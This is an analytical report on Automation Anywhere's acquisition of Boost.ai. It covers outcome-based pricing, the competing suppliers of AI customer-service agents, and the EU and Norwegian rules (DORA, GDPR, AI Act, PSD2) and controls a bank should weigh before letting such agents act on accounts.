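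Aisera and Boost.ai overlap most where each sells outside its main market. Aisera mostly serves employees but also sells customer-service agents. Boost.ai mostly serves customers, but one of its largest clients has used its software to answer employees' HR questions, according to Patria. Automation Anywhere could keep Aisera for employees and Boost.ai for customers, which would be the easiest division to explain. But a company that uses Aisera for customer service, or Boost.ai for HR, might then be using the product that gets less investment.

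### Charging for finished work

Business software companies have traditionally charged for each user, or "seat", so they can lose revenue when AI agents do work that employees used to do. Suppose an IT help desk pays €1,200 a year for each of 100 seats, or €120,000 in total. When Automation Anywhere bought Aisera, Shukla said customers could need up to 40% fewer seats for such software. With 40% fewer seats, the help desk would pay its supplier €48,000 less a year. Automation Anywhere could charge €30,000 for the agents' work and still leave the customer €18,000 better off.

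Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for each finished piece of work. Shukla said that Automation Anywhere "charges for work done rather than underutilized seats". In July 2026, the company reported its largest outcome-based contract so far. It will record the revenue only as the project reaches agreed stages.

The example below uses invented numbers to show why such a supplier might want to own the chat software too. A bank receives 10,000 lost-card requests a year, and each one costs €8 if an employee handles it. The supplier charges €3 for each request its software finishes and spends €1 on every request, finished or not. The chat software understands 9,000 of the requests and passes them to the automation platform, which finishes either 80% or 95% of them. Employees handle the rest.

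| | Platform finishes 80% | Platform finishes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests finished by software | 7,200 | 8,550 |
| Supplier's income | €21,600 | €25,650 |
| Supplier's profit | €11,600 | €15,650 |
| Bank's total cost, including employees | €44,000 | €37,250 |

The bank would have paid €80,000 without the software, so it saves money in both cases. The supplier also has a good reason to improve the platform, because the higher success rate raises its profit by €4,050.

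If two separate companies supplied the two halves and split the €3 equally, the automation company would receive only €2,025 of that gain. It would then lose money on an improvement that cost €3,000 a year, even though the two companies together would come out ahead. At the lower success rate, the chat company would go unpaid for 1,800 requests that it had understood correctly, because software it didn't control had failed.

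Separate suppliers therefore tend to charge for their own part of the job, such as each conversation or each bot run. The bank may then pay both even if the card was never blocked. A single owner can set one price for the whole job and fix whichever half fails more often.

Automation Anywhere could have gotten much the same result from a careful contract with Boost.ai, without buying it. But the two companies would have had to agree on how to determine who was at fault for each failure, which is often unclear when a request passes through several systems.

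Outcome-based pricing also moves risk to the supplier, which has to pay for computing whether or not the job succeeds. In the example, the supplier would lose money if its software finished fewer than a third of the requests. Boost.ai had already accepted some of this risk. Its leaders said in 2024 that they were confident enough in its success rate to "put this into our contracts". A profitable owner can bear that risk more easily than a small company that depends on its shareholders for cash.

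The weak point is that the supplier counts its own successes. After the sale, one company produces both the conversation transcript and the work log. If it wrongly counted 500 of the bank's requests as finished, the bank would pay €1,500 for unfinished work and another €4,000 for employees to do it.

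## How does the combined product compare with its rivals?

Automation Anywhere says that owning Boost.ai lets it compete with both big software suppliers and newer AI companies, according to Dina. Most of those rivals already sell agents that hold a conversation and then act on it, so the combination isn't new. Automation Anywhere's advantage is its long experience of operating other companies' programs, including old ones without an API. That should help a bank with many old systems much more than one whose systems all have good APIs.

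The table compares how each kind of supplier accesses the systems where the work is done. UiPath is another large RPA company, and the AI laboratories are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that develop LLMs.

| Supplier | Where it starts | How it acts in other systems | How it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation Anywhere with Boost.ai | The conversation and the office work behind it | APIs and screen bots | Yearly contracts tied to the number of bots, and some contracts for outcomes |
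| Salesforce | The customer record | Connectors and prebuilt actions | Subscriptions, and a fee per resolved issue for one agent |
| ServiceNow | Requests to IT and other departments | Connectors and prebuilt workflows | Subscriptions and usage |
| NiCE with Cognigy | The phone call or chat | APIs, and bots on employees' screens | Users and usage |
| Sierra | The conversation | Probably mostly APIs | Outcomes |
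| UiPath | Office work | APIs and screen bots | Licences and usage |
| AI laboratories | The AI model | APIs, and models that operate a screen | Users and usage |

None of these suppliers seems to have published how often its agents finish a request that crosses several companies' systems, so we can compare which systems the products can reach but not how reliably they work across them.

### Salesforce and ServiceNow

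Salesforce sells CRM software, so its agents have access to the customer's history from the start. Its current product, Agentforce, works by text and by phone. Salesforce advertises more than 270 connectors that give the agents live data from other systems.

Reading data is easier than changing it, though. An agent might be able to read in the core banking system that a card is active but have no way to block it. Salesforce also offers more than 300 prebuilt "subagents and actions", but doesn't say how many change records outside its own software. A bank would probably have to build the card-blocking action itself.

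Agent Script, another part of the product, runs critical steps in a fixed order and leaves the rest to an LLM. Boost.ai's Action Hooks divide the work in much the same way. In November 2025, Salesforce also bought Apromore, whose software, according to Salesforce, shows how work moves through all of a company's systems, including those from other suppliers. Automation Anywhere bought FortressIQ for a similar purpose. Apromore could show an insurer that a change of address passes through three programs, but other software would still have to make the change in each one.

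The customers that Salesforce names mostly show its product handling conversations rather than work across systems. Florida Prepaid, a state college savings programme, uses the phone agent for routine questions. The recruitment company Adecco says it now pre-screens every candidate instead of 10%. Zing Health, a US health insurer, comes closest to describing work across systems. It praises the integration between its website, call centre and "backend platforms", but gives no figures.

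In June 2026 Salesforce agreed to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, whose customer-service agents compete with Salesforce's own (Stanciuc, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, 2026). Like Automation Anywhere, Salesforce is buying a second conversational product.

ServiceNow keeps records of employees' requests to departments such as IT and HR. According to Kahn, it bought Moveworks to add agents that perform tasks for people, often by using other software. But Moveworks mainly serves employees, so ServiceNow competes more directly with Aisera than with Boost.ai. ServiceNow might be a good choice for a bank that already uses it to manage card disputes, but a less obvious one for answering customers who have just lost their cards.

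Salesforce and ServiceNow both bought small RPA companies in 2021, so Automation Anywhere isn't the only supplier with bots for old programs. But bots are a sideline for them, and a bank with hundreds of awkward screens to automate would have good reason to prefer a specialist.

### NiCE and Cognigy

Contact-centre suppliers build their products around handling calls. NiCE's software queues callers, assigns them to employees, records conversations and plans staff shifts. Cognigy added AI agents that can take a call before an employee does. Lufthansa, for example, uses them for passenger requests such as refunds and rebooking, which require changes in other systems.

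NiCE has also sold RPA for years, chiefly bots that help call-centre staff with the programs on their screens. It therefore has both the RPA and the conversational AI that Automation Anywhere has just combined, plus the call-centre software that sits between them.

NiCE has an advantage when an AI agent fails, because it can pass the caller to an employee within its own system, whereas Boost.ai has to connect to another company's call-centre system. Automation Anywhere's bots probably cover a wider range of work, since its customers also use them in finance, HR and IT. When a bank customer reports a lost card, that wider range matters only if NiCE can't easily connect to the bank's difficult systems.

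### Sierra

Automation Anywhere called Boost.ai its "front door" on 24 November. A day earlier, Sierra's founders, Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, had written in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that AI agents would become "the digital front door for every company".

Sierra is raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Lightspeed. It had raised $950 million in May at a valuation of $15.8 billion, according to Stanciuc. Its annual recurring revenue passed $400 million in October, so the new valuation is at most 75 times that revenue. It is also more than four times what Sacra estimated Automation Anywhere was worth in 2022, although Automation Anywhere already had more revenue then than Sierra has now.

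Sierra can use the money to fund research and to sell at a loss for a long time, though the money isn't evidence that its agents are better. Automation Anywhere can spend more than Boost.ai could alone, but probably not as much as Sierra.

Sierra also weakens the argument that regulated companies need a specialist like Boost.ai. It lists JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, HSBC and Prudential Financial as customers, and claims that some of the most regulated companies "deploy AI the fastest". The evidence for these customers varies, as Sierra links JPMorganChase to a customer story but HSBC only to the sign-up page for a Sierra event in London.

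Santander, which Boost.ai counted as a customer in 2021, is also on Sierra's list. Santander has separate banks in many countries, so different parts of the group may well use different suppliers. Still, Sierra evidently won business from a group that had already signed with Boost.ai.

The best-documented use is at Guardian, a US insurer, which recently gave Sierra's agents a million dental calls a year, according to Stanciuc. DNB's Boost.ai agent has 2.5 million conversations a year, so Boost.ai can already work at this scale, though in chat rather than on the phone. Stanciuc doesn't report how many of Guardian's callers get what they need without an employee's help.

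Besides answering questions, Sierra's agents can take card payments through the payment company Stripe, and Sierra charges for outcomes such as "a loan originated" or "an insurance claim paid". Agents like these probably rely mostly on APIs. If a bank's core system had no API, someone would have to add one or supply a bot. Automation Anywhere could have supplied the bot, but now that it owns Boost.ai, it would be helping a direct competitor.

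Sierra's AI tool Ghostwriter is another threat. The customer sets goals and limits, and Ghostwriter builds, tests and deploys an agent, then reviews the agent's conversations and suggests improvements. If such tools also become good at connecting agents to a company's systems, Automation Anywhere's ready-made connectors will lose some of their value.

### UiPath and the AI laboratories

UiPath is the rival most like Automation Anywhere. Its bots also work through screens and APIs, and its Maestro product assigns steps to agents, bots and people, much as Automation Anywhere's Mozart does. These parts are so similar that a bank comparing only them would have to choose based on details such as price, the bots it already has and its staff's skills.

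Buying Boost.ai lets Automation Anywhere also offer that bank a customer-facing agent that other banks have used for years. But the bank could instead use Sierra or Cognigy to talk to customers and UiPath to automate the work behind them. It would then have more choice over each half, though it would have to deal with two suppliers when a job failed.

Smaller competitors are assembling similar packages. HCLSoftware (2026) plans to add Robotiq.ai's bots to HCL UnO Agentic, its product for coordinating AI agents and business applications.

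The AI laboratories start with the model. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build agents, connect them to their own systems and set what each agent may do. The insurer State Farm was among the first customers OpenAI named. A bank that bought from a laboratory would get new models early but would have to design more of the customer service itself.

OpenAI is also Automation Anywhere's partner. Automation Anywhere needs the AI labs' models to be good, but if they become good enough, customers may buy directly from the labs.

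### Building in-house, and BMO's card agent

A large bank can also build its own agents. The Canadian bank BMO, for example, has built software that deals with cards, though it is for employees rather than customers.

BMO announced AI Agent Assist, a tool to help with credit card transaction problems, on 6 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026). PYMNTS describes it as designed for "in-house use", but BMO may have bought some or all of the technology rather than built it.

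BNN Bloomberg's *Big Five banks leaning into AI while reporting higher Q4 profits* (2026) reports that BMO, announcing its results in early December, said agentic card servicing was shortening calls and helping employees find information faster. The article gives no figure for either effect. PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026) reports that BMO's income rose by 10%, but the tool probably had little to do with the rise, because the quarter ended on 31 October, before BMO had announced the tool.

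Bank of America gives a clearer measure for EricaAssist, its own tool that summarises for call-centre employees why a customer is calling and suggests what to do next. More than 18,000 employees use it, and the bank says it has cut the average call by nearly a minute (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). If each employee hypothetically took 40 calls a day, a minute per call would save 12,000 hours of work a day.

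That is a large saving for software that leaves an employee in charge of every call. Before buying an agent that replaces a card on its own, a bank should compare it with one that helps an employee do the job faster. The second kind saves less per call, but the employee can catch a wrong suggestion before it affects the card.

Other Canadian banks are investing in AI. According to BNN Bloomberg, TD uses it for routine contact-centre requests and to review loan documents, and RBC plans "agentic personal advisers". TD's loan document review is similar to what Automation Anywhere sells.

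Building agents in-house gives a bank more control and saves it the supplier's profit margin. But the bank then has to maintain every connection and retest the agents whenever a model changes. A bank with thousands of engineers can do that, but small savings banks usually can't, so they are more natural customers for Boost.ai.

### The case for a neutral layer

Automation Anywhere's main argument is that a bank's work uses systems from many suppliers, so none of those suppliers should own the software that coordinates it. Salesforce has little reason to make its agents work as well with a competing CRM as with its own. Automation Anywhere sells neither a CRM nor a core banking system, so it has less reason to favour one.

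A shared layer can also reduce the number of connections. If a bank had six systems, each with its own agent that passed work directly to all the others, the bank would need 15 links (6 × 5 ÷ 2). With a shared layer, it would need only six, one for each system. For 20 systems, the number would fall from 190 to 20. Real savings would be smaller, because many pairs of systems never exchange anything and standards such as MCP make each link cheaper to build.

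Replacing a system also becomes easier. If the bank bought a new CRM, it could change one connection and keep the rest of its lost-card process. Without the shared layer, the process might be part of the old CRM, and the bank would have to rebuild it.

The argument is strongest for a bank with many old systems, the kind of customer that RPA suits best according to Sacra's *Automation Anywhere for Messy Enterprise Stacks*. It is less relevant to a young online bank, which may have chosen its software partly for its APIs.

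But Automation Anywhere is no longer neutral about whose agents talk to customers, because it now earns more if the bank also buys Boost.ai. A bank that prefers Sierra has to wonder whether the platform will support Sierra's agents as well as it supports Boost.ai's. The bank may also become dependent on the layer, because moving hundreds of processes from Mozart to Maestro could be as hard as changing a CRM.

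### The case against it

The companies whose software holds a customer's records control other software's access to them. They can limit the number of requests, charge for each one or keep the best functions for their own agents. In 2025, Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its messaging product, to stop other software companies from copying messages in bulk through the API. The same year, the process-mining company Celonis sued SAP, accusing it of using fees and restrictions to keep competitors away from customers' data. SAP contested the claims.

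Fairly small fees could take much of an automation supplier's profit. Suppose the supplier makes a yearly profit of €15,650 from one bank's lost-card requests, 9,000 of which reach its platform. If each request needed five API calls and the core banking supplier charged €0.20 per call, the fees would total €9,000. The automation supplier would have to give up more than half its profit or charge the bank more.

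A screen bot can work without the API, but it needs a user account. The software licence may forbid automated use or require a more expensive account for it.

Banks have some protection. A big bank can insist on access when it renews a contract, and a supplier that refuses may lose the contract. Core banking suppliers also have less reason than Salesforce to block outside agents, since most don't make their money from customer-service software. The CRM supplier is therefore more likely to block access, but the CRM step matters least in the lost-card job.

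Stronger AI models may be a bigger threat than access fees. Since late 2024, Anthropic has offered models that can operate a computer by looking at the screen, choosing where to click or type, and repeating. OpenAI followed in early 2025. These models can often keep working after a screen redesign that would stop a bot.

General AI models weaken a large part of the traditional RPA business. Building and repairing bots takes skilled work, and companies pay for software that makes it manageable. They need much less of that software if a model can learn to use a screen from a written instruction. Models can also write the code for API connections, which makes it easier for a bank to build its own.

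A customer might even have his own computer-using agent sign in to the bank's website and block the card, without talking to Boost.ai's agent. *BMO CEO says don't give AI agents your banking info* (Lagerquist, 2026) reports that BMO's chief executive, Darryl White, thinks it is a bad idea to give AI agents account numbers, passwords and PINs. That is sensible advice for now. If banks later offer customers' agents a safe way to sign in, fewer customers may need the bank's chat window.

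### The automation companies' reply

Models can use computers, and Automation Anywhere already sells UI agents that do. Automation companies argue that businesses still need software to limit what a model does, keep the cost down and record the result.

The strongest part of the reply concerns permissions. A model that signs in with a clerk's account can use every function the clerk can, including ones unrelated to lost cards. A fixed process can limit it to one task and one permitted action. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) argues that banks have to settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. Security adds to the pressure on banks, and Scotiabank's chief executive, Scott Thomson, called cybersecurity threats "the No. 1 risk", according to BNN Bloomberg.

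Whether a bot or a model is cheaper depends on how often the job is done. A bot repeats its steps for almost nothing, while a model has to interpret each screen every time. Suppose a bot costs €5,000 a year to maintain, and a model needs no maintenance but costs €0.30 per job. The bot is then cheaper above about 16,700 jobs a year. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of mistakes.

| Jobs per year | Bot | Model at €0.30 per job | Model at €0.15 per job |
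|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | €5,000 | €300 | €150 |
| 10,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 | €1,500 |
| 50,000 | €5,000 | €15,000 | €7,500 |

The bot becomes cheaper than the model above about 17,000 jobs a year. If the model's price halves, the threshold rises to about 33,000. Cost therefore favors bots for very common jobs, but less so as models become cheaper. A bank could also use a model to write and repair the bot, and let the bot do the daily work. That would keep bots in use but reduce what the bank pays for help with them.

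Audit trails give automation companies a smaller advantage, because a bank can log everything a computer-using model does too, including a picture of every screen. But a fixed script follows the same steps each time, so an auditor can check it once and then look for exceptions. There is much more to check with a model, which may take different steps for each customer.

These are good reasons to put controls around a model, but several companies can supply those controls. Salesforce has Agent Script, OpenAI's Frontier includes permissions for each agent, and a large bank can write its own rules. Automation Anywhere has the best chance with banks that already run its bots, because many of the permissions, logs and connections to old systems are already in place.

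## What must a bank or insurer check before relying on the combined product?

A bank that uses Boost.ai now has a supplier with a US owner, and it may soon have an agent that changes customers' accounts as well as answers questions. The new owner is mainly a reason to reread contracts and check where data goes. The agent's ability to change accounts matters more, because staff can correct a wrong answer more easily than they can recover a payment. The bank remains responsible to its customers and its supervisor for what the software does.

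### What EU law requires of the supplier contract

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their computer systems and the companies that supply them. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the European Banking Authority's page *Preparations for reporting of DORA registers of information*. Under the law, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), a firm remains "fully responsible" for meeting its obligations when a supplier does the work.

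The strictest contract terms apply to software that supports a "critical or important function", broadly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's services, finances or compliance. A chat agent that explains mortgage terms probably doesn't support one, but it probably would if it became the main way to block a card at night. The bank should therefore repeat its assessment before it lets the agent take actions such as blocking cards, even if the contract stays the same.

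| Subject | What DORA requires | What to check after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Contract register | A list of all technology contracts, showing which support critical functions | Does the entry cover the agent's new tasks? |
| Location | The countries where the supplier works and stores data, and notice before these change | Will US staff or data centres play a part? |
| Subcontractors | Whether the supplier may subcontract critical work, and on what terms | Will Automation Anywhere become a subcontractor? |
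| Audit (critical functions) | Access for the firm, its auditors and its supervisor | Does this include Automation Anywhere's platform and logs? |
| Exit (critical functions) | A tested exit plan and a transition period | Can the bank take its transcripts and process designs with it? |

The EU's template for the register also requires each supplier's ultimate parent company, so the sale changes Boost.ai's entry even if all the other details stay the same.

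Under DORA, a bank's contract with a supplier must let the bank end it if a material change in the supplier's situation could affect the service. A change of owner doesn't automatically qualify, and a rebrand wouldn't, but the departure of most of Boost.ai's engineers might.

The sale may also create a concentration problem. A bank that used Automation Anywhere's bots and Boost.ai's chat agent had two independent suppliers until November. DORA requires firms to consider the risk of relying on closely connected suppliers for critical functions. This bank's exit plan should now cover losing both products at once, for example in a dispute over price.

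Subcontractors make the supplier harder to supervise. A single phone call about a lost card might involve Boost.ai, a speech-recognition company, an LLM supplier, Automation Anywhere and one or more cloud companies. DORA requires the bank to assess whether such a chain would stop it from monitoring the service properly.

A small savings bank may find its audit rights hard to use, since it is unlikely to send its own inspectors to San Jose. It can share auditors with other banks, and the contract may allow other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The EU also supervises some technology suppliers directly, but its first list of 19 companies, published in November 2025, included neither Boost.ai nor Automation Anywhere.

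### How DORA applies in Norway

Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the European Economic Area (EEA). DORA took effect in Norway on 1 July 2025, according to *Forslag til endringer i DORA-forskriften, finansforetaksforskriften og forskrift om systemer for betalingstjenester* (2025), a consultation paper from Finanstilsynet, the country's financial supervisor. Norway's parliament, Stortinget, made Finanstilsynet responsible for enforcing DORA. Finanstilsynet can fine firms for breaches, according to its *Forordning om digital operasjonell motstandsdyktighet i finanssektoren (DORA)*.

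Norwegian firms must notify the supervisor at least 30 days before a contract for a critical function, or a significant change to one, takes effect. This comes from RegAlert's *Guidance on Reporting ICT Service Agreements* (2025), a summary of Finanstilsynet's guidance. Letting an existing chat agent block and replace cards could well be a significant change. If so, a bank starting on 1 March 2027 would have to send notice by 30 January.

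Many firms must also hire specialists to imitate a real attack on their systems, usually at least once every three years, according to Finanstilsynet. The next test should include any agent with access to the core banking system, because anyone can type instructions into its chat window, which gives attackers a new way in.

### Customer data and the United States

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, the bank is the "controller" of its customers' data because it decides what the data is for. Boost.ai is normally a "processor", which handles the data on the bank's instructions.

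Nothing public shows that any customer data has moved to the United States because of the sale. A change of owner isn't a transfer in itself. If Boost.ai keeps the data in the EEA and nobody outside the EEA can access it, the GDPR's rules on transfers don't apply.

Technical support could easily involve a transfer of customer data to the United States. An Automation Anywhere engineer in California might open a Norwegian customer's chat to find out why his card wasn't blocked. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, treats such remote access as a transfer even if the file stays on a server in Norway.

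Boost.ai would first need the bank's permission to use Automation Anywhere as a sub-processor. Many contracts give general permission in advance, in which case Boost.ai has to announce the change and give the bank a chance to object. The bank may first learn of a transfer through a routine email about an updated list of sub-processors, so someone at the bank needs to read these emails.

The transfer also needs a legal basis. Since July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has allowed transfers to US companies that certify under it, and a bank can check the public list for Automation Anywhere. The bank and its suppliers can also rely on the EU's standard contractual clauses, which require them to assess whether US law would prevent the recipient from complying with the clauses.

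The bank would be sensible to have the clauses ready in any case, because the EU's top court struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court upheld the current framework in September 2025, but Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed. The bank should check the status of that appeal before it relies on the framework.

With a US owner, data on servers in Norway may still be subject to US legal orders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can order cloud and communications companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. Whether Automation Anywhere controls its Norwegian subsidiary's data depends largely on how the group is organised and who can access the systems. Encryption protects messages less than stored backups, because the software has to decrypt a message to answer it.

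The bank can reduce all these risks by sending less data. To block a card, Automation Anywhere's platform needs details that identify the customer and the card, but not the whole conversation.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot or an AI phone agent. The notice must come at the start of the first interaction unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission wants that exception read narrowly, so a bank shouldn't rely on it for a phone agent with a human-sounding voice and natural background noise.

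The duty falls on the system's "provider", usually the company that developed it. But an organisation can also become the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. DNB's customers talk to "Aino", for example, so it isn't obvious whether DNB is the provider. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for asset managers from the Norwegian law firm BAHR, recommends settling the question with the supplier before launch. Either way, the bank should make sure the notice appears, because it takes only one sentence and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

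Agents placed on the market before 2 August probably need the notice too. BAHR describes the transparency rules as applying to systems placed on the market from that date, but the Commission gave older systems extra time only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated text and sound in machine-readable form, and that time ran out on 2 December. Automation Anywhere's half of the product doesn't have to give notice as long as it never communicates with customers.

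Norway hasn't adopted the AI Act yet. Teige (2026), in *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reports that the government opened a consultation on the EU's latest amendments on 30 October. The government hopes to put a bill to parliament in spring 2027, and BAHR thinks the law is unlikely to take effect before mid-2027. But the EU act already covers firms outside the EU if people in the EU use their AI's output, so a Norwegian bank whose agent answers customers in Sweden is probably covered now.

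From 2 December 2027, much stricter rules will apply to some uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not to blocking a card. A bank that first uses an agent to collect loan applications might later let it assess the applicants, and the stricter rules could then apply even though the bank has bought nothing new.

### Proving who the customer is

A customer can ask about card fees without proving who he is, but he has to prove it before he can move money. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which Norway also applies, banks must use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, online access to payment accounts, and other remote actions that carry a risk of fraud. The customer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something he knows, such as a password; something he has, such as his phone; and something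 he is, such as his fingerprint.

For online payments, the bank must also link the customer's approval to the exact amount and payee. If a phone agent hears "fifteen thousand" when the customer said "five thousand", the approval screen on the customer's phone shows 15,000 kroner, and he can refuse. If the software changed the amount after he approved it, the approval would no longer be valid. The rule exists to prevent fraud, but it also lets the customer catch an agent's mistakes if he reads the screen.

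Exceptions to strong authentication include some small payments and transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. Transfers of the second kind are an obvious early task for an agent, so the bank may have to add its own confirmation step. If a bank skips strong authentication where the law requires it, the bank bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently.

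The agent should open the bank's normal login process and never ask for a password or code in the chat, because anything the customer types there may end up in the transcript. Asking for codes in the chat also teaches customers to give them to fraudsters who imitate the bank.

### When a lost card counts as reported

In the United States, a customer's share of the losses on a stolen card can depend on when she reports it. Federal rules limit that share, under Regulation Z for credit cards and Regulation E for debit cards. This matters to MSU Federal Credit Union in Michigan, whose Boost.ai agent already locks credit cards.

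| Card | When the customer reports the loss | Most she can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | At any time | $50, for charges before the report |
| Debit | Within two business days of learning of the loss | $50 |
| Debit | Later than that | $500 |
| Debit | More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No limit on transfers after the 60 days and before the report |

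Card networks often promise customers more protection than this, but a bank still has to apply the legal limits correctly.

Under both rules, a customer's report counts once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, whether or not a particular employee receives it. A message to the bank's own chat agent very probably counts as soon as she sends it, even if the agent then fails to block the card.

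Suppose a customer learns on a Monday that her debit card is missing. Her two business days end at 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 p.m. | A thief spends $300 |
| Wednesday, 11:40 p.m. | The customer tells the agent that she has lost her card |
| Wednesday, 11:41 p.m. | The first attempt to block the card fails |
| Thursday, 12:10 a.m. | The thief withdraws $400 |
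| Thursday, 12:20 a.m. | A retry blocks the card |

She reported the loss in time, so she owes $50 and the bank covers the other $650. If the bank's records showed only when the card was blocked, she would seem to have reported it late. The bank might then charge her $50 for the first purchase and $400 for the withdrawal, which is $400 too much, and it probably wouldn't notice the error.

The bank also needs to keep the customer's original words. If the agent mistook "I left my card on the bus" for a question about lost property and closed the chat, the core banking system would have no record that she had reported the card lost. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that a chatbot may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking her legal rights.

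European rules put more of the risk on the bank. Under PSD2, a customer normally owes at most €50 (450 kroner in Norway) for losses before the report, though he may owe more if he was grossly negligent. After the report, he owes nothing unless he acted fraudulently. The bank must be able to give him the means to prove, for 18 months, that he made the report. The text message that the platform sends him afterwards could serve as this proof if it also gave the time of his first message.

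### Who answers for the agent's mistakes?

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

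The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than an action on an account. But an insurer whose agent tells a customer that her policy covers a flooded basement should expect the same kind of claim, even if the policy document excludes floods.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DORA already prevents European banks and insurers from handing responsibility to the supplier.

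A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It will rarely help a bank's customers, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

A bank or insurer may be able to recover the cost of the agent's mistakes from the supplier, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability, for instance at a year's fees. Suppose an insurer pays €125,000 a year and the agent wrongly closes 400 claims, which cost €1,000 each to put right. Under that cap, the supplier would pay at most €125,000 of the €400,000, leaving the insurer at least €275,000 to pay.

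If the bank has separate contracts with Boost.ai and Automation Anywhere, each contract may exclude faults caused by other companies' products. The bank should ask for terms that treat the two products as one service when a request fails between them.

### Controls to put in place before launch

Boost.ai's guardrails limit what the agent may discuss, but the bank should set limits on the agent's actions in the systems that carry them out, so that a misunderstanding in the chat can't override them. The bank should also limit how often the agent may act. A bank that normally blocks 30 cards an hour could stop the software and alert staff when it reaches 100 in an hour, so that a fault doesn't block 10,000 cards overnight. Staff also need a way to switch off the agent's actions without stopping it from answering questions.

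Whether an employee must approve the agent's decision should depend on the harm a wrong decision could do. The GDPR restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them, the person can usually ask for a human review. An insurer might therefore let the agent pay small claims that meet fixed conditions and send every proposed refusal to an employee. For the review to be more than a formality, the employee needs the time and authority to reach a different decision.

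A useful test of the records is whether an employee who wasn't involved can reconstruct a case from start to finish. An LLM may word its reply differently if the conversation is run again, so the bank needs to store the original messages and replies, the documents the LLM received, the software versions, each request to another system and its result, and any approvals. The two products' clocks must also agree. If one runs three minutes fast, the log could show the bank blocking a card before the customer reported it missing.

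These records contain personal data, so the bank can't keep them forever. For lost-card reports in Europe, the 18-month rule is a sensible minimum, and the bank may need to keep them longer if a dispute is still open.

Customers also need a way to reach a person, especially when the agent has tried to act and failed. The bank can test this by reporting a test card as lost at three in the morning, with the connection to the core banking system switched off. Somebody on duty should receive the case within minutes, along with the time of the first message.

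PSD2 requires a bank to let customers report a lost card at any time. If it doesn't, the customer generally owes nothing for losses on the card, even those from before they got through. The bank therefore needs a telephone line that works when Boost.ai's software and Automation Anywhere's platform are both down, and staff who can block a card without either.
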